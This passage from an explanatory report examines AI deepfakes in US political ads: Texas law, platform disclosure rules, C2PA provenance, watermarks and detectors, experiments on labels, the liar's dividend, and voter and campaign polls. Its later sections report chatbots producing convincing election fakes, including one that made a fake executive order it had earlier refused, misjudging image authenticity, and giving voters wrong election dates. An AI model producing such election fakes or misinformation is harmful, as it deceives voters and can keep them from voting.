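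Texas has one of the strictest deepfake laws in the country, but it did not apply either. The ad came out almost eight months before the general election, outside the law's 30-day window. Common Dreams, writing about a later Talarico ad, reported that the law covers only state races. If so, it would not protect a U.S. Senate candidate at any time. Even if the law did apply, prosecutors would have to prove intent to deceive, and the defendant could cite the ad's label in defense.

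In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill to require disclosure in political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but it stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Which platform rules applied depended on how the committee distributed the video. It posted the ad from its own account on X, where Google's and Meta's rules don't apply. If it also paid to run the ad on YouTube, it had to tick Google's disclosure box, and Google would have generated a label for the in-stream version. If it paid to run the ad on Facebook, it had to disclose the deepfake to Meta.

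Meta's rule did cover some later ads. In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, released six AI-made ads about Talarico, including one in which he wears a dress and sings about transgender children. The ads gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to Meta ad library figures in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). Meta's rule required the group to declare any that looked realistic. Texas law still required nothing of the group, because the November election was more than four months away.

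The NRSC voluntarily added the only notice on the March ad. In a state with a label law, the dispute would have been over whether faint type in a corner was clear enough, and a court could have decided that.

### Harbath's views on legislation

Harbath discussed regulation most fully in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Explainer Episode 63*, a Federalist Society podcast recorded after Taiwan's election in January 2024 and before Indonesia's on 14 February. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the FCC's ruling, the FEC's decision or any particular state law.

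She did not mention the New Hampshire robocall by name on the podcast either, but she said that the media would debunk deepfakes of people as prominent as Biden "pretty darn fast". They did in this case, and Poynter had published the Biden campaign's denial by primary day. But a correction in the press doesn't necessarily reach everyone who answered the phone, and the people who made the call had chosen who would receive it.

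Harbath worried most about audio, because it gives listeners fewer contextual clues than video, and about races below the top of the ticket. She cited a Baltimore school principal who said a recording of him making offensive remarks was an AI fake. (Police later charged the school's athletic director with making it.) She asked what would happen if a similar recording of a candidate for Congress or a city council appeared in a place with little local news and overworked fact-checkers, where a few votes could decide the result.

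Existing law addresses these concerns only in part. The FCC's ruling protects a council candidate as much as a president, but only from fakes delivered by phone. State laws can cover the smaller races that national reporters ignore. But the Texas ban, as Dale describes it, applies to deepfake videos, so it would not cover an audio clip like the one in Baltimore.

Harbath said on the podcast that the United States has some regulation in this area at the state level, if not necessarily at the federal level, contrary to the common complaint that it has none. She was curious to see how the state rules would work. She expected self-regulation to come first, as she also told PBS that February.

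Harbath's sharpest criticism was of labels, the remedy that most states have chosen. She feared that some regulators would decide "let's just put a label on it" and think they had finished. She said that people tire of labels, may not read or understand them, and see them on small phone screens. She compared them to the cookie notices that European rules have spread across the web. Farid's experience with the Talarico ad fits her description. But her objection leaves legislators in a difficult position, because labels are also the remedy most likely to survive in court, and she did not say what to enact instead.

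Harbath thought regulators had neglected the vendors who make fake videos and news stories for campaigns and others, and she wanted more attention to what they should be allowed to do. The Kramer case shows why this matters, since he needed a magician, voice-cloning software and a phone company to carry out his plan. The FCC made the phone company pay a penalty. ElevenLabs, whose software the magician is believed to have used, banned the account involved, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Michigan Public. Most state deepfake laws let candidates sue the sponsor of an ad but give them little recourse against a vendor who made the fake for someone else to publish.

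## What labels and watermarks can and cannot do

Every disclosure rule depends on somebody knowing that an ad contains synthetic media. The advertiser usually knows and can declare it. Everyone else has to rely on information attached to the file, a signal hidden in the picture or sound, or software that looks for traces of AI.

### How each method works

A self-declared label, like the one Google shows when an advertiser ticks a box, works for ads made with any tool but fails if the advertiser doesn't tick it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups in which eighteen people discussed labels. They were especially critical of self-disclosure because they expected malicious users not to disclose.

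Under C2PA, an industry standard for provenance metadata, the software or camera that makes a file attaches a cryptographically signed record of the tool, the author and the editing history. Platforms can read this record and label the post, and Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the standard. But the record can get lost as people copy and share the file, and platforms that don't support the standard may remove it. Platforms then can't use metadata to tell a fake that has lost its record from a genuine photograph without one. From 2027, California will bar platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, according to Bloomberg Law.

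A watermark is part of the image or sound, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. The AI company's system embeds it, often while generating the content, and software designed for that watermark detects it. Editing and repeated copying can degrade the signal until the software misses it. If a campaign uses a tool that adds no watermark, the software cannot identify the content as AI-generated.

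After-the-fact detectors don't need cooperation from the advertiser or the AI company. They look for small traces left by AI generation and estimate how likely it is that the material is synthetic. They are less reliable on altered files and on material from AI models they were not trained on, and they sometimes flag genuine material as synthetic.

False alarms matter a great deal when most of the material is genuine. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected text and images from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025 and used an OpenAI model to flag AI-made images. They checked 505 of the flagged images on X and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them.

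That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had tested the model on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had classified as AI-made. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of the 340, or about one in ten of the genuine images. On X it flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so if it wrongly flagged genuine images at the same rate there, false alarms could account for every flag. Most state laws also require labels only on deceptive material, so many of the images that were AI-made would not have needed one.

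None of these methods shows whether content is honest. They flag a truthful ad made with AI but not a genuine clip with a misleading caption.

### Chatbots as detectors

Since 2 August 2026, California has required large AI providers to put hidden marks in what their systems generate, to let users add a visible label, and to offer a free detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The law applies to providers with at least a million users, so a campaign could still use a smaller provider that doesn't mark its output.

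The early results were poor. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, journalists and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies that make AI tools. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator. The law requires each company to detect only its own output, so a reporter with a suspicious video might have to try a dozen detectors. Negative results from all of them would not prove the video genuine.

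Most voters will not do that, but some will ask a chatbot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center ran between February and August. The researchers first gave six chatbots false election claims in text, and all six declined to endorse them, even under pressure. They then asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and one of a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

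When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. They still failed when the researchers repeated the test after California's law took effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, says this is because most chatbots don't look for the digital labels that the law requires. A voter who asks a chatbot about a fake image can therefore get a wrong answer even when the image's hidden mark is intact.

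The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible label on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT now answered the same kinds of request with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements.

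These failures matter more because many voters want to use chatbots to fact-check claims. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that in a poll Harbath ran in May, 43% of the voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it for this purpose. Her headline put the tools' error rate at 90%, which overstates the finding because the figure counts answers with a partisan lean or a citation to foreign state media as well as factual errors. The figure comes from Forum AI, a company that she advises as an expert.

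### What labels do to candidates

Among experiments, Americans writing label laws most directly cite *In Disclaimers We Trust* (2024), by Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and three co-authors. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Each watched two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. The candidates appeared as Republicans, Democrats or neither, and the ads carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or none.

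Brennen explained the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Labels made viewers think less of the candidate who had used AI. This happened when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party, probably because viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that the ratings could hardly fall further. Brennen gave no figures for the effects but called them "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label.

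The result for attack ads surprised him most. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding a label lowered their opinion of the attacker but did not measurably change their opinion of the target.

The wording mattered too. Michigan's label describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" and showing speech or conduct that did not occur, but does not mention AI. Viewers who saw it tended to blame ordinary video editing. Florida's reads "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence", which identifies the technology but not whether anything in the ad is false. Michigan's wording is better for voters who see a deepfake, because they need to know that the event never happened. In *Deepfakes in Elections*, Underhill and Kuckuk relied on the NYU experiment when they told Vermont legislators that it is not clear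 from research that labels work.

In a later study, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants showed viewers two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one made without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Each version appeared with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad made without AI, where the notice was false, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Larger type reduced trust more, and many viewers missed the smaller type.

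Political consultants have an interest in fewer label requirements, and the trade magazine doesn't report the sample size. The word "manipulated" in the notice could also have caused much of the drop. Still, the test on the ad made without AI is a good one, because nothing in that ad could have justified the loss of trust.

The privacy group EPIC argues in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* that a label on a deepfake alerts viewers that the person shown did not say or do those things, which helps them check the facts. If viewers then think less of the campaign that made the deepfake, the label has arguably worked as intended. But that argument doesn't justify the same penalty for a candidate who used AI to remove background noise from her own speech, and a campaign that deceives viewers without labelling its deepfake avoids the penalty altogether.

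In 2024 Harbath complained that regulators might add a label and think they had finished. By mid-2026 she had an alternative, at least for campaigns. "Disclosure is a framework, not a label", she wrote in Anchor Change shortly before a briefing on 11 June, and she compared the notice "AI was used" to "computers were involved". She wants each campaign to publish a policy explaining where it uses AI and what humans review, and to make disclosure more specific the closer AI gets to the voter. She thinks a chatbot should identify itself and an ad should disclose an AI-generated image, but an email that a person wrote and AI tightened probably needs no notice.

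This would spare trivial uses the penalty that Brennen found and give voters more information than a generic label. But like the checkbox, it depends on campaigns' willingness to disclose. The post discusses disclosure by campaigns and AI companies but not watermarks.

### Whether unlabelled fakes gain credibility

If some posts carry warnings, people may assume the rest have passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and researchers had already found it with fact-checking labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested for something similar with AI labels in a survey of 1,354 people in Europe and the United States.

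Participants judged 24 social media posts, each with a true or false claim and a human-made or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels, another group saw a label on every AI image, and for the last group a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled. Labels slightly raised the rate at which participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images, from 82.1% without a label to 84.9% with one.

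The labels also had side effects. People who saw them were less likely than the control group to believe true claims that came with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true, although it only describes how an image was made.

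The evidence is less direct for unlabelled AI fakes, which matter most for election ads. Participants did worse on false claims with AI images when some labels were wrong than when all were right. But the missing warnings alone could explain that, even if participants didn't trust unlabelled images any more than usual. Most AI ads carried no label in 2026, so there is a real risk that viewers will trust unlabelled fakes more, but only if they have noticed labels on other ads.

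Experiments with text have found milder effects. Altay and Gilardi, whose work the same paper discusses, found that AI labels on headlines reduced trust even in true ones but did not make unlabelled headlines more believable. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a test on a representative sample of British adults, in which a label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article but had few broader effects. These results may not hold for images or political videos.

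### The liar's dividend

Better fakes also help people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real, and reporters and spectators had filmed it from many angles.

That denial was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there. A politician recorded in a private room would have far fewer witnesses to contradict him. But the public cannot ignore such denials, because the Baltimore principal whom Harbath mentioned in 2024 appears to have been telling the truth when he called a recording of him fake.

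Labels and watermarks do little to stop politicians from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. The absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, and if a detector wrongly flags a genuine recording, a lying politician could cite the result. Provenance metadata is more useful because it can support a genuine recording as well as expose a synthetic one. YouTube, for example, shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when C2PA metadata confirms it. But many genuine recordings will have no such metadata, and someone who leaks a recording may not want it to contain information about who made it.

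Synthetic media may also weaken trust over time. Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, "and also the less that they might care". If people do come to care less, better detection will not solve the problem.

### What voters want and what campaigns do

The public still wants disclosure. In a May poll of 1,010 likely voters that Harbath conducted with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 57% said disclosure of AI-generated content was very important to them, and another 21% said it was somewhat important. Anchor Change reports the answers but not the full question.

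In the same week, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults a more specific question, whether a campaign that uses AI to write, edit or generate messages should "be required to disclose that AI was used". According to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% answered "always", 9.9% wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8.0% wanted it only for misleading content. Another 3.5% wanted no requirement.

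Both polls found support for disclosure, but they asked different questions. Harbath asked likely voters how much disclosure mattered to them, while Verasight asked all adults whether it should be compulsory, and people can support a requirement without caring much about it. Verasight's respondents also want more disclosure than Harbath does, since "always" would cover the email tightened with AI, which she would probably exempt. Only 8% chose labels on deceptive uses alone, the approach most states have taken. Participants in the NYU experiment also liked that approach least.

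None of this shows that labels work. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, although the labels had made participants slightly worse at judging claims. People can reasonably want to know how an ad was made just for the sake of knowing, but that is a different argument for labels than protecting people from deception.

Campaigns have their own reasons not to disclose their use of AI. Verasight found that 44.7% of adults would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites and ads, while 11.0% would be more likely to. Respondents probably overstate their reaction, given how small the effects were in Brennen's experiment, but a campaign manager might not want to risk losing votes by disclosing.

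Harbath and three other newsletter writers and consultants surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May, split roughly evenly between the parties. Of those using AI for material that voters see, 12% always disclosed it, and 31% did not disclose it or had not decided. A third of all respondents had no AI policy. The 12% amounts to about eight people at most, so it is a rough guide to the industry. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, Harbath said her "gut" told her that campaigns avoid disclosure because it might change how voters feel about the message and the candidate, a worry that the experiments suggest is justified.

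### How much difference the fakes make

A label can prevent only as much harm as the fake would have done. Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, because large numbers of voters are hard to persuade by any means and media effects are complex. Cheaper and more realistic fakes do not remove either obstacle. If they are right, labels on most AI ads would bring little benefit, and their side effects on honest material would matter more.

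Their evidence comes from 2024, when American campaigns spent very little on AI ads, so it cannot establish what happened in 2026. It is also more informative about national results than about the close local races that worried Harbath.

Harbath agrees with them that deepfakes get too much of the attention. "We hear so much externally about deep fakes", she told Campaigns & Elections, but the survey showed campaigns using AI mainly behind the scenes. She sees more urgency than they do. In May she wrote in Anchor Change that "the risk here is real" and that now is the time to influence how companies build these systems.

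She meant mainly the risk there that chatbots misinform voters, which Simon and Altay's doubts about persuasion do not rule out. She cited the think tank Demos, which found AI services giving Scottish voters wrong election dates and falsely telling them they needed identification at polling stations. A voter who believes either claim might miss the chance to vote without changing their mind about any candidate, and a label on a campaign ad would not prevent that.
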